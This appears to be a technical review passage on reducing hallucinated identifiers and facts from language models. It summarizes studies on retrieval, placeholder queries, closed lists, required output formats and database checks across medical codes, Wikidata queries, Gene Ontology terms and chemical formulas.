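Three studies measured how well a model matches phrases to HPO terms when given 20 retrieved candidates to choose from. Hier and colleagues used signs and symptoms from descriptions of genetic diseases of the nervous system. Garcia and colleagues used whole case reports, so their system also had to find the relevant phrases. Song and colleagues combined seven existing datasets of phrases.

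| Study | Test | Model from memory | Nearest entry alone | Model with candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hier and colleagues | 1,820 phrases | 62% (GPT-4o) | 69% | 85% (GPT-4o) |
| Garcia and colleagues | 77 case reports | F1 of 0.12 (Llama 3 70B) | not reported | F1 of 0.80 (Llama 3 70B) |
| Song and colleagues | 13,390 phrases | not reported | 80.8% | 86.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

GPT-4o's 62 percent from memory is far above its 8.8 percent on the whole of HPO. The test probably contained more common terms, and an expert had removed 203 phrases that were vague or otherwise hard to match. When GPT-4o and the other models answered incorrectly from memory, they usually gave the right term, or nearly the right one, with the wrong identifier. Retrieval removes that problem because the prompt lists each candidate with its identifier.

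The older GPT-3.5 Turbo improved more than GPT-4o, from 51 to 88 percent. However, Hier and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to help judge whether matches were correct. Experts made the final decisions, but they could see the model's assessments, which may have been biased towards its own answers.

In Song and colleagues' test, the nearest entry was correct for about four phrases in five. Training the search on HPO's own synonyms raised accuracy to 82.6 percent by moving synonyms of one concept closer together and pushing similar labels of other concepts further away. A language model then ranked the 20 nearest concepts using their labels, synonyms and definitions, which raised accuracy to 86.7 percent.

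The choice of language model made little difference. On a smaller set of 2,100 phrases, Claude Opus 5 scored 88.6 percent and three other models scored between 87.2 and 87.7 percent. The embedding model mattered more, since a language model can't choose the right entry if the search doesn't find it. Replacing OpenAI's embedding model with BioBERT lowered accuracy from 87.7 to 82.4 percent.

Accuracy depended most on the phrase's wording. The full system was right for 99.9 percent of phrases that used the same words as an HPO label or synonym, but only 58.1 percent of those that shared no words with one. Adding common phrasings to the file as synonyms could therefore help a great deal. Garcia and colleagues did this, expanding their index to more than 54,000 phrases. Their system also accepts exact matches without using the language model to choose.

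Song and colleagues' test includes only phrases that have a correct HPO term, and their system always returns a term. The scores therefore don't measure how it would handle a phrase that HPO doesn't cover.

### How much retrieval helps with clinical codes

A language model can be given the right diagnosis and still produce the wrong code. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), a model could send unlimited questions to a program that had the official description of each correct ICD-10 code but never revealed the code. The model scored an F1 of only 44 out of 100. A system that looked up codes by their descriptions did better on the same test.

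One of the model's reported mistakes was to write M54.50 instead of M54.5, the code for low back pain. But M54.50 is one of three narrower codes that replaced M54.5 in the US version of ICD-10 in October 2021. The model's answer may have come from a newer edition than the one used in the test.

Anjos de Almeida and colleagues tested retrieval on the International Classification of Primary Care, which has about 1,300 categories. They searched 73,563 labelled expressions for matches to 437 short phrases in Brazilian Portuguese. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.43 from memory, while taking the first search result scored 0.80. Of the 33 models that chose from the search results, 28 scored above 0.80, and the best scored 0.87. GPT-4o improved to at most 0.74 with the search results, so it must have rejected some correct first results. A developer should therefore check that the language model's choices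 are more accurate than taking the first search result.

Eryılmaz and colleagues tested their correction system on artificial discharge letters, using a model they had already fine-tuned to extract diagnoses, procedures and drugs. Retrieval raised the model's F1 score from 0.73 to 0.87 for full ICD-10 codes and from 0.63 to 0.73 for procedure codes. The score hardly changed for ICD-10 chapters, the broadest level, where it was already 0.96. Retrieval mainly corrected the later characters of the code. The true gain for full ICD-10 codes may be smaller, since the paper also reports a score of 0.84 for them without retrieval.

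Retrieval can eliminate nearly all nonexistent codes and still leave most codes wrong. Born and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hospital discharge summaries and asked for SNOMED CT identifiers. When the models worked from memory, 19 to 55 percent of the distinct identifiers each model wrote didn't exist in the current US edition. When they chose from five retrieved candidates per phrase, GPT-5.2 gave no nonexistent identifiers and the two Claude models gave one each. The share of retired identifiers also fell, from around 4 percent to less than 1 percent.

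With retrieval, however, only 16 to 20 percent of the models' answers were correct, and the models found 23 to 25 percent of the codes in the reference answers. One likely reason is that the index contained only SNOMED CT's formal names, while the summaries were full of abbreviations such as MCV. Born and colleagues also didn't try to find the best number of candidates.

Born and colleagues' measures give conflicting results on whether retrieval improved coding overall. In one setup, precision was much higher without retrieval, at 68 to 72 percent. But another score, which compares the text assigned to each concept with the annotators' choices, rose from 5–9 percent to 12–15 percent with retrieval. Accuracy is hard to judge because the reference answers came partly from a commercial system made by their own company. The count of nonexistent identifiers doesn't have this problem, because it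 depends only on SNOMED CT.

Fine-tuning can work better for ICD-10 than it did for HPO. In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 74,260 pairs of codes and descriptions. Exact matches rose from under 1 percent to 97 percent. After further training on varied wording, the models gave exactly the right code for 69 percent of real clinical notes.

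## Giving the model identifiers before, during or after it writes a query

A query to a knowledge graph usually needs several identifiers. A designer can supply them before the model writes the query, while it writes, or afterwards. Walter and Bast (2026), in *GRISP*, use the example "Where was the director of Pulp Fiction born?" In Wikidata, the query that answers it is:

```
SELECT ?place WHERE {
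  wd:Q104123 wdt:P57 ?d .
  ?d wdt:P19 ?place .
}
```

Q104123 is the 1994 film, P57 is "director" and P19 is "place of birth". The query finds Quentin Tarantino and returns Knoxville.

### One question, three designs

Giving the model identifiers **before** it writes a query is ordinary RAG, with the question as the search text. The prompt might list "Q104123 = Pulp Fiction", "P57 = director" and several other records, and the model copies the ones it needs. If "born" in the question doesn't retrieve "place of birth" (P19), the model can't copy that identifier and may write a property from memory.

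An example prompt from Sharma and colleagues contains the question of which voice actresses of *South Park* are also singers. It lists identifiers for *South Park*, "voice actor" and three people, but lacks the ones the query needs for "singer" and for a person's occupation. Bekbergenova and colleagues reduce the risk of such omissions in MetaboT by looking up each named entity separately before an agent writes the query.

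**During query writing**, the model can call search functions, as in *GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025). For the example question, it could search for "Pulp Fiction" and find both the film and Q351718, the item for pulp fiction in general. After choosing the film, it could search its properties for "director", run part of the query, and then look for a property that gives Tarantino's birthplace. Each search can build on earlier results, but the extra steps take time, and the model may skip one.

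**After.** The model writes the query with labels in place of identifiers:

```
SELECT ?place WHERE {
  "Pulp Fiction" "director" ?d .
  ?d "place of birth" ?place .
}
```

A separate search program, the retriever, then replaces each label with an identifier. The model doesn't write any identifiers, so it can't invent them. But it has to guess how the graph arranges its facts without having seen them. For example, Wikidata has a single item for "governor of Ohio", Q17989863. A model that wrote separate labels for "governor" and "Ohio" could get a correct identifier for each and still produce a query that fails.

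### Testing placeholders against RAG

Sharma and colleagues compared RAG with their own placeholder method, Post-Generation Memory Retrieval (PGMR). In PGMR, the model gives each placeholder a label and a short description, such as "Albert Einstein" and "German-born theoretical physicist". The retriever searches a memory of stored identifiers for that exact label. If it finds no match or several, it uses embedding search on the label and description together. They argue that searching with the placeholder works better than searching with the question, because the placeholder has the same form as the stored records.

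Both methods were tested on LC-QuAD 2.0, a collection of 30,000 questions with matching Wikidata queries. GPT-4o was given 25 worked examples in each setup, plus the 10 closest records in the RAG setup.

| GPT-4o on LC-QuAD 2.0 | From memory | RAG | PGMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with a hallucinated identifier | 81.02% | 4.88% | 0.01% |
| Queries whose entity identifiers all match the reference | 7.04% | 82.27% | 79.12% |
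| Queries whose property identifiers all match | 50.11% | 65.86% | 68.10% |
| Queries that match as a whole | 2.82% | 27.21% | 51.24% |
| F1 score of the answers | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Removing nonexistent identifiers didn't ensure that the remaining ones were right. In a test of 6,000 questions, about one of PGMR's queries still had a hallucinated identifier, but in 21 percent of its queries the entity identifiers differed from those in the reference. With RAG, they differed in 18 percent, and at most 5 points of that can be due to hallucinated identifiers, so at least 13 percent of the RAG queries used only identifiers from the memory and still had the wrong set of entities. Some of these queries may have left out or added an entity, which the score counts the same as giving an entity the wrong identifier.

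RAG matched the entities slightly more often than PGMR. The gap was larger on QALD-10, a smaller set of harder questions. There, all of GPT-4o's entity identifiers matched in 75 percent of queries with RAG and 65 percent with PGMR. None of the PGMR queries on QALD-10 had a hallucinated identifier, while 11 percent of the RAG queries had at least one. PGMR's answers were still somewhat better, with an F1 score of 0.51 compared with 0.47.

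PGMR chose entities more accurately when Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the language model for the task. On LC-QuAD 2.0, Llama 3.1 8B matched all the entities in 94 percent of queries with PGMR and 90 percent with RAG. The much smaller T5-Small matched them all in 93 percent with PGMR and 74 percent with RAG. Training may have taught these models to write labels and descriptions the way Wikidata does, whereas GPT-4o had to infer this from 25 examples.

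Another test used only questions with at least one identifier that was absent from the training data. T5-Small's entity matches fell from 43 to 3 percent when it wrote identifiers from memory, but only from 93 to 90 percent with PGMR. As in Pericharla and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning taught the model the identifiers it had seen and little about the others. PGMR avoids this problem because the model only has to write a recognisable label.

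### What the memory contained

PGMR's memory held only the identifiers that appear in the dataset, including those in the test questions, so the retriever chose from a small collection that always contained the right one.

Sharma and colleagues counted any identifier outside the memory as hallucinated, even if it exists in Wikidata. GPT-4o's 81 percent hallucination rate therefore includes both nonexistent identifiers and real ones for entities that the dataset doesn't mention. PGMR's rate is near zero by design, because its retriever can only return identifiers that are in the memory.

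Sharma and colleagues tested a larger memory by adding irrelevant Wikidata entities until it was nine times its original size. The share of queries that Llama 3.1 8B got entirely right fell by about 4 percent. This is encouraging, but the enlarged memory was still far smaller than Wikidata. GRASP's index of Wikidata covers 85 million entities, many of which share names. The added entities were also easier to reject than similar ones would have been, because they were irrelevant.

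GRISP, which also uses placeholders, searches the full index. With a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, it got an F1 score of 0.74 on LC-QuAD 2.0, while PGMR got 0.89 with Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies used different test samples and scoring rules, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much the small memory helped.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether PGMR could decline to answer. They removed randomly chosen entities from the memory, which made some questions unanswerable. The system refused to answer if the best match for any placeholder fell below a similarity threshold. Raising the threshold produced more correct refusals but lowered accuracy on questions the system could still answer. A threshold of about 0.85 gave the best balance.

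In *GenSPARQL*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off on small graphs of World Cup teams and players and of Nobel laureates. They asked three language models for lists of names, then used embedding search to match the names to entities in the graph.

| Threshold | Share of named entities found | Share of matches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 79% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 83% | all but one match |
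| 0.80 | not reported | 91% |
| 0.70 | not reported | 64% |
| 0.50 | not reported | 7% |

At a threshold of 0.85, the search failed to match "United States" because the graph uses the label "USA". Lowering the threshold to 0.8 added only wrong matches among the national teams, such as matching Australia to USA. As with the HPO phrases, no single threshold separated correct matches from wrong ones, even with only 48 teams.

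### Searching while writing in GRASP

GRASP needs no training for a particular graph. Its instructions list the available graphs and describe how to proceed. The model can search for entities by name and for properties by meaning, list facts, run trial queries, and then submit an answer or give up. Each search returns up to ten results.

Walter and Bast tested five sets of functions with the same model, Qwen2.5 72B. All five let the model run queries, and the four with search also let it list facts from the graph. The table gives F1 scores. ComplexWebQuestions uses Freebase, a discontinued knowledge graph that researchers still use for testing.

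| Search functions | ComplexWebQuestions | QALD-10 (Wikidata) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Entities and properties | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| The same, plus search among one entity's properties or one property's values | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Search restricted by a pattern of subject, relation and object | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Search restricted by any SPARQL query | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

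Adding search and the listing function improved the average by about half. The differences between the kinds of search were much smaller. Restricting a search with a SPARQL query is in theory the most powerful option, but it had the lowest average of the four. In early trials, Walter and Bast had noticed that the model often struggled with the more advanced functions or used them only for simple searches.

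The choice of model mattered too. On QALD-10, Qwen2.5 scored 0.39 with 7 billion parameters and 0.62 with 72 billion, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.73.

Even with GPT-4.1, GRASP produced invented identifiers. Walter and Bast found that the model tended to skip the property search and make up properties, even after its queries had failed. Ranaldi and colleagues found that models remember many common properties correctly, so skipping the search often works, which may be why the model did it. Walter and Bast tried rejecting any query with an identifier that no earlier call had returned, and early results were positive. Yock and colleagues' tools applied the same rule to medical codes.

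Searching also doesn't guarantee that the model will understand how a graph is organised. DBLP, a graph of computer science publications, links a paper to the papers that cite it only through a second identifier for the same paper. GRASP repeatedly searched for a direct link and didn't find the indirect one.

A stricter design requires the model to find all the identifiers before it writes any of the query. LinkQ, a system described in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025), works this way. On 120 Wikidata questions of five types, its accuracy ranged from 54 to 92 percent, depending on the type, compared with 13 to 54 percent for GPT-4 alone.

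LinkQ also shows users the label and description of each identifier and a diagram of the query. But a well-formed query with real identifiers can still be wrong, and in a study with 14 practitioners, some trusted wrong answers because the query looked sensible. Before running the query, one was certain that the answer would be correct, and four accepted answers without checking them.

### Using the graph to narrow the choices

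GRISP combines placeholders with searches of the graph. A small fine-tuned model first writes the query with labels as placeholders. The system then fills in the placeholders from left to right, using each chosen identifier to limit the options for the next.

In the *Pulp Fiction* example, GRISP first retrieves candidates for the film's title, and the model picks Q104123. The system then queries Wikidata for the film's properties and searches only those for "director". Once it has P57, it searches the properties of the film's director for "place of birth". At each step, the model can also choose "None".

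If GRISP had chosen the general item for pulp fiction instead of the film, it would have found no suitable property for "director", returned to the previous step and tried the film. Relationships in the graph can thus reveal a wrong identifier that would pass an existence check. They would help less with two films of the same name, because both have directors.

GRISP also rejects a finished query that returns no results. This catches many wrong combinations, but when the graph lacks the fact, GRISP could replace a correct query with a wrong one that returns a result.

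Walter and Bast compared GRISP with GRASP on QALD-10. GRISP scored 0.45 and took 6.4 seconds per question. GRASP scored 0.73 and took 22 seconds with GPT-4.1, and scored 0.62 and took 47 seconds with Qwen2.5 72B. GRISP used a model with 7 billion parameters, so its lower score doesn't show that placeholders are inherently less accurate.

All these systems try to get the identifiers right before they return a query. *InteracSPARQL* (2025) instead corrects a draft query by searching again for identifiers that look wrong.

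### Correct entities with the wrong properties

*SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) supplies the model mainly with example queries and a summary of the graph's schema. The system splits a question into simpler parts and, for each part, retrieves up to 20 similar questions with their queries. It also retrieves the classes that seem relevant, such as "Protein" and "Gene", with the properties each class can have. After the model writes a query, a validator compares it with the schema.

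When Smeros and colleagues removed each of these components, accuracy fell most without the examples, followed by the information about classes and then the validator. A worked example helps because it contains correct properties in the right positions. Examples also helped GRASP, where three similar questions with their queries raised GPT-4.1 mini's score on ComplexWebQuestions from 0.24 to 0.64.

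How much the schema helped depended on the graph. It made little difference for DBpedia, a well-known graph extracted from Wikipedia, probably because the model had already learned some of the schema in training. SPARQL-LLM did best on DBpedia with only the most common quarter of the schema, partly because several classes share a name. For a private company's graph, which the model couldn't have seen, accuracy improved as the prompt included more of the schema.

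Smeros and colleagues also classified the system's errors on 100 English questions about DBpedia:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Property or class with the wrong prefix, such as dbp:origin for dbo:origin | 20 |
| Mistake in the reference query | 11 |
| Extra column in the results | 4 |
| Wrongly encoded characters in an entity's address | 3 |
| Different property with the same meaning | 2 |
| No query | 2 |
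| List query where the reference asked for yes or no | 1 |

Only 3 of the 43 errors concerned an entity's address, while 22 concerned a property or class. DBpedia's entity addresses are readable, for example dbr:Apollo_11, so a model can often work them out from the name. Properties are harder because DBpedia has several with similar or identical names. For example, dbo:origin and dbp:origin both mean "origin", so checking that the identifier exists and fits its label wouldn't show which one the query needs. A query with the right singer but the wrong "origin" property can return nothing or incomplete data.

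The people who wrote the reference queries also sometimes chose the wrong property. For a question about the date of Apollo 11's Moon landing, the reference query used the correct entity but retrieved the launch date. SPARQL-LLM's query was for the landing date, so its answer was counted as wrong. The reported accuracy is therefore somewhat too low.

In a 2026 competition, SPARQL-LLM scored 0.72 on English questions about DBpedia, while GRASP scored 0.33. On English questions about a company's graph, they scored 0.85 and 0.53. These differences can't be attributed only to retrieval before writing versus search during it, because SPARQL-LLM used GPT-5.2 while GRASP used GPT-5.4-mini, and SPARQL-LLM's examples included the previous year's test questions.

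### Choosing from a closed list of 82 tools

If a collection is small enough, a designer can put every permitted name in the prompt. Menxhiqi and Marinova (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation*, tested this with a website that recommends engineering software from a list of 82 products. The product names aren't opaque identifiers, but the experiment separates measures that many systems combine:

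- *records*, which put database entries about relevant products in the prompt
- *a closed list*, which gives all 82 names and tells the model to recommend nothing else
- *a required format*, which makes the model answer in JSON, a structured data format, with fields for each tool's name and number

They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in January and February 2026, making 6,912 calls in total. The table gives the share of recommended names that weren't on the list, averaged over the three companies' standard models.

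| Measures in use | January models | February models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Records | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| Closed list | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| Required format | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Records and closed list | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| All three | 6.8% | 7.5% |

Across all the models, including those with a "thinking" mode, the share of invented or unlisted names fell from 59–74 percent with no measures to 3.3–14.9 percent with all three. The closed list alone accounted for most of the improvement. Thinking modes didn't significantly reduce the errors when all three measures were in place.

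The starting figure is high partly because a model without the list can't determine which products the website includes. For example, GPT-5.2 recommended Altium Designer, OrCAD and Cadence Allegro, which are real products but aren't on the list. With all the measures in place, it recommended KiCad and two calculators from the list.

Menxhiqi and Marinova checked the 197 most frequent unlisted names across all the setups, which covered about three quarters of the mentions. Of these mentions, 59 percent were real products missing from the list, 23 percent were slightly wrong names for listed products, and 18 percent were general labels such as "Practical Tips". None was an invented product. But invented names may vary from one answer to the next, so they could be more common among the rare names they didn't check.

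Across all the setups taken together, most of the remaining unlisted names were real products, according to the abstract. But with all three measures in use, about 7.4 percent of all mentions were unlisted, and real products accounted for only 2.9 percent of all mentions. The closed list removed most of the real alternatives, so slightly wrong names and labels made up a larger share of the remaining unlisted mentions.

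Each answer recommended several tools, so even a low error rate per name can affect many answers. About half of the answers under the full setup still contained an unlisted name. Software could catch unlisted names by checking every name against the list before showing the answer.

### Required fields can encourage invention

Without records or a list, the required format raised the share of unlisted names by 10 percentage points for the January models and 15 for the February models. For GPT-5.2, the share rose from 60 to 85 percent.

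Menxhiqi and Marinova suggest that the required fields create "slot-filling pressure": the format requires a tool name, so the model supplies a plausible one from its training even when it has no suitable tool. They present this as a hypothesis that needs further tests. If it is right, the effect should weaken when the format allows an empty field.

Part of the increase may come from the counting method. In JSON answers, the software counted whatever appeared in the name field as a tool, including labels such as "Practical Tips". In ordinary text, it looked for known products and typical product names. A check found that it missed 27 names in 25 ordinary text answers and only one in 25 JSON answers. This difference probably explains a few points of the increase, but not all of it.

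*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested the effect of required fields more directly, though not with identifiers. Usman asked thirteen models to describe the public reaction to social media posts. The input gave the number of likes and replies but not the text of the replies, so any description was made up. Each model answered in ordinary text, in a JSON form with an "insufficient evidence" option, and in a form that required an answer.

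| Model | Invented in ordinary text | Invented with the option | Invented with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's results fit the slot-filling hypothesis closely. It almost never invented a reaction when it could decline, and always invented one when the form gave it no way to decline. But most of the other models invented reactions even in ordinary text, and giving them the option to decline helped little. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented nothing in the required form because it refused to fill it in, which would cause an error in software that expects JSON.

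The type of field also mattered. In a second test, GPT-5.5 had to report a customer's mood and quote the customer from a call that had no transcript. It invented a mood in all 20 cases because the form offered only a fixed set of moods, but it never invented a quotation because it could write "no quote available" in the text field.

Like the mood field, an identifier field that accepts only "HP:" and seven digits has no room for an explanation. A safer form would let the model leave the field empty, or would take only the entity's name from the model and have the lookup software fill in the identifier.

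## Checking identifiers against a database and correcting them

Software can also check an identifier after a model has written it. Checking only that the identifier exists will miss a real identifier that belongs to something else. AI4Curation therefore advises curators to have the model supply both an identifier and its official label, and to check both. An identifier that the model made up or recalled incorrectly is unlikely to match the label.

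### Requiring the official label as well

For a term from the Gene Ontology, the model would write:

```
term:
  id: GO:0005515
  label: protein binding
```

A program looks up the identifier in the database and accepts the pair only if the model's label matches the database's label, so it would reject "DNA binding" here. The method also works for journal articles, where the model must give both the PubMed number and the title.

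LinkML's *Anti-Hallucination Guardrails* describes a tool that automates this check. LinkML is an open-source language for describing data formats, and its tool also tests whether a term comes from the part of the vocabulary that a field allows. LinkML gives examples for a field that accepts only biological processes:

| Identifier | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GO:0007049 | cell cycle | Passes |
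| GO:0005634 | nucleus | Fails, because a nucleus is part of a cell and not a process |
| GO:9999999 | made up term | Fails, because the ontology has no such term |

The nucleus example would pass both an existence check and a label check, but the restriction on the field catches the error.

Some errors pass all three tests. If an article reports that a protein binds DNA and the model writes GO:0005515 with the label "protein binding", the identifier and label match but describe the wrong function. A record that links "cell cycle" to an unrelated gene also passes, because the tests check the term and not the claim about the gene.

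Correction can even introduce this kind of error. When a label doesn't match its identifier, LinkML's tool reports the expected label and the one it found, and LinkML recommends returning this message to the model for another attempt. A model that wrote GO:0005515 with "DNA binding" can then pass by changing the identifier to GO:0003677, which stands for DNA binding, or by changing the label to "protein binding". The second option is easier because the message contains that label, but it is wrong if the article was about DNA. Hier and colleagues found that models are usually more accurate with terms than with their identifiers, so it would be safer for the software to keep the label and look up its identifier.

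The check can also reject correct pairs. Vocabularies sometimes rename terms, so a pair that passed last month may fail today. The Monarch Initiative, which maintains a collection of disease records, avoids sudden failures by checking against a saved copy of the labels and reviewing any changes before it updates the copy. New terms can also fail if they are missing from an old copy. LinkML's tool rejects identifiers it can't find by default, but it has a lenient setting that accepts them, whether they are new or invented.

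As of July 2026, LinkML's *Gallery* listed several public projects that used the tool, including one that checks terms in AI-assisted gene reviews. Neither LinkML nor AI4Curation reports how many errors the method catches in practice.

### What remains after an existence check

Born and colleagues measured how many of the wrong identifiers were real ones. In one part of their SNOMED CT test, the models assigned codes from memory to phrases that the researchers had marked.

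| Model | Codes that don't exist | Correct, out of all codes | Correct, out of codes that exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 29.8% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 45.3% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 38.8% | 48.1% |

Rejecting every nonexistent code would still leave about half of the remaining codes wrong for the Claude models and about two-thirds wrong for GPT-5.2. Some of the codes counted as wrong may be reasonable alternatives to the reference answers.

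The last digit of each SNOMED CT code is a check digit, which software can calculate from the other digits, as with a credit card number. The models usually got this digit wrong when they invented a code. Born and colleagues' figures imply that a format check that includes it would reject 97 to 99 percent of the distinct nonexistent codes in this test, without consulting a database. Most vocabularies in this field, including HPO, Gene Ontology and PubChem, have no check digit, so an invented identifier can have a valid format.

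The check digit doesn't detect retired codes, which remain in the database marked "inactive", so the software has to read each code's status. Some other codes came from extensions to SNOMED CT, such as those of Britain's National Health Service and the American healthcare company Kaiser Permanente. These codes are genuine but don't belong in a record that uses the standard US edition.

### Returning the correct value

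Rejecting an invented identifier doesn't help the model find the right one, so the model may invent another when it tries again. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, built a system that gives the model the correct value whenever a check fails. They tested it on facts about molecules and crystals, not identifiers, but the task is similar because the model has to recall an exact value that can be checked against a database.

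Suppose a model says that the formula of ampicillin, an antibiotic, is C16H18N2O4S, which is actually the formula of penicillin G. The system works as follows:

1. A program searches the answer for checkable claims and links each value to the nearest name. Here it links the formula to ampicillin.
2. It runs the cheapest check first, which tests whether the formula is well formed. This formula passes.
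3. It looks up ampicillin in PubChem, finds C16H19N3O4S and flags the mismatch.
4. It gives the correct formula to the model and asks it to write the answer again.

If no check fails, the program leaves the original answer unchanged. It uses fixed rules and text patterns instead of a language model, so it always gives the same result for the same text. Anyone can trace a flag to a database record or a rule.

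The program used format checks to settle 40.9 percent of the claims it could check, and it settled 48.7 percent by looking up a formula or a crystal's space group (the type of symmetry in its atomic structure). It settled the other 10.4 percent with tables of properties such as formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The program allows numbers to deviate somewhat from the reference, such as by up to 0.15 electronvolts per atom or 25 percent for formation energy. Polat and colleagues also included a quantum-chemistry calculation as a last resort, but the system never needed it.

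### Results for four models

Polat and colleagues tested four models on 528 prompts, giving each model every prompt three times. The prompts covered compounds ranging from well known to recently reported. Without correction, the models made no errors in the formulas of the best-known compounds, but 58 percent of their formulas for the most recently reported compounds were wrong.

Correction reduced the overall share of wrong formulas from 22 to 4 percent. The system had to supply a reference value for 31.5 percent of the answers about formulas, whereas RAG supplied one for every prompt. Polat and colleagues therefore report 3.2 times fewer retrievals.

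Fewer retrievals don't necessarily make the system cheaper. It averaged 1.75 model calls per answer, compared with one for RAG, and Polat and colleagues estimate that the whole test cost $46 with correction and $26 with RAG. The program also needs a PubChem record to check a formula, so the reduction applies only to the values it passes to the model.

The results varied widely by model. The last two columns show how many answers correction fixed, minus the number it broke.

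| Model | Wrong formulas before | Wrong formulas after | Net formulas fixed | Net formation energies fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% | 23 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% | 58 | 1 |

Nearly all the improvement in formulas came from DeepSeek and Qwen, which made the most errors, while GPT-5.5 had almost none to correct.

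The stronger models did seem to benefit on a harder subject. Polat and colleagues asked for the half-lives of 63 radioactive isotopes, including very exotic ones. With correction, the share of correct answers rose from 88 to 99 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 93 percent for GPT-5.5. Polat and colleagues call these gains suggestive because neither was statistically significant after they adjusted for multiple comparisons.

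The comparison with RAG depends on whether answers in which the program couldn't find a formula count as failures. The 22 and 4 percent figures leave these answers out. If they count as failures, 25 percent of answers failed with correction and 43 percent with RAG. But in about two-thirds of these RAG answers, the correct formula was in the text, where a person would have found it, and the program had failed to link it to the compound.

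Telling the model to restate the retrieved value helped a lot with formation energies. With RAG, only 1 percent of answers then failed, compared with 33 percent with correction. If it is already clear which value the user needs, retrieving that value at the start and requiring the model to repeat it may work better.

### The error equation

Polat and colleagues express the effect of correction as an equation:

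$$e_1 = e_0(1 - r_d r_p) + (1 - e_0)\phi\rho$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $e_0$ | Share of claims that are wrong before correction |
| $e_1$ | Share of claims that are wrong after correction |
| $r_d$ | Detection rate: the share of wrong claims that the program flags |
| $r_p$ | Repair rate: the share of flagged wrong claims that the model then gets right |
| $\phi$ | Share of correct claims that the program flags by mistake |
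| $\rho$ | Share of those mistakenly flagged claims that the model then gets wrong |

A claim can be wrong after correction in two ways. It may have started wrong and never been fixed. A fix requires the program to detect the error and the model to repair it, which happens with probability $r_d r_p$, so the share of claims that start and stay wrong is $e_0(1 - r_d r_p)$. Or the claim may have started correct, and a mistaken flag led the model to change it. This adds $(1 - e_0)\phi\rho$ to the share of wrong claims.

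For molecular formulas, the measured rates were $e_0 = 0.22$, $r_d = 0.82$ and $r_p = 0.97$. Polat and colleagues treat the second term as negligible, which gives:

$$e_1 = 0.22 \times (1 - 0.82 \times 0.97) = 0.045$$

Of every 1,000 formulas, 220 are wrong at first. The program detects about 180 of them, and the model repairs about 175 of those. That leaves about 45 wrong, or 4.5 percent, close to the observed 4 percent.

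The equation must hold for any system that flags and rewrites claims, as long as the same claims are readable before and after. The close match therefore shows that the measured rates are consistent with each other, but it isn't evidence for a theory of how models behave. The second term wasn't quite zero. Among 444 combinations of a prompt and a model, correction fixed 86 formulas and broke 6.

The equation helps find the weakest step. Repair rates ranged from 80 to 97 percent across the kinds of claim, and detection rates from 19 to 94 percent. Models readily copy a correct value when given one, so the gain depends mostly on how many errors the program finds.

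For example, about 31 percent of formation energies were wrong at first, and the program detected only 19 percent of those errors. Repairing every detected error would still have left about 25 percent of the values wrong, close to the observed 24 percent. If the program had detected 82 percent of the errors, as it did for formulas, repairing only 80 percent of the detected ones would have reduced the share of wrong values to about 11 percent. In one extreme case, Qwen got 59 percent of its formation energies wrong, and the program flagged none of the 57 errors it could have caught, so correction barely helped.

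Detecting more errors is of little use if the system doesn't also supply the right values. Polat and colleagues added a second detector, which flagged a claim if the model gave different values when asked repeatedly. Detection of wrong formation energies rose to about 94 percent, but accuracy didn't improve. The new detector didn't provide a reference value, and only 46 percent of the flagged answers were correct after the model rewrote them. It also flagged 94 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers.

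### Missed claims and false alarms

Some errors went undetected because of formatting. The program could read C9H8O4 but not C₉H₈O₄, which uses subscript characters. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Polat and colleagues tested separately, wrote its formulas with subscripts and got half of them wrong. The program missed nearly all these errors, so correction made no difference. Converting subscripts to ordinary digits would have avoided the problem, but the researchers had finalized the program before the test and didn't change it afterwards.

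Other checkers also misread text. *Crystalyse* (Nduma, Park and Walsh, 2025) describes a materials-design agent that blocks any property value that didn't come from a tool. In one test, all eight of the filter's flags were false alarms. Among other mistakes, it misread "+0" and took numbers in chemical formulas for property values.

In *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, Cook and Masala (2026) check descriptions of molecules in two ways. Their software uses RDKit to check statements such as "this compound has a hydroxyl group" against the molecule's structure, and it searches DrugBank, a database of drugs, for other terms. The structural check can show that a statement is false, but a term's absence from DrugBank may only mean that it is uncommon. Cook and Masala warn that mistakes in extracting claims from the text carry over into both checks.

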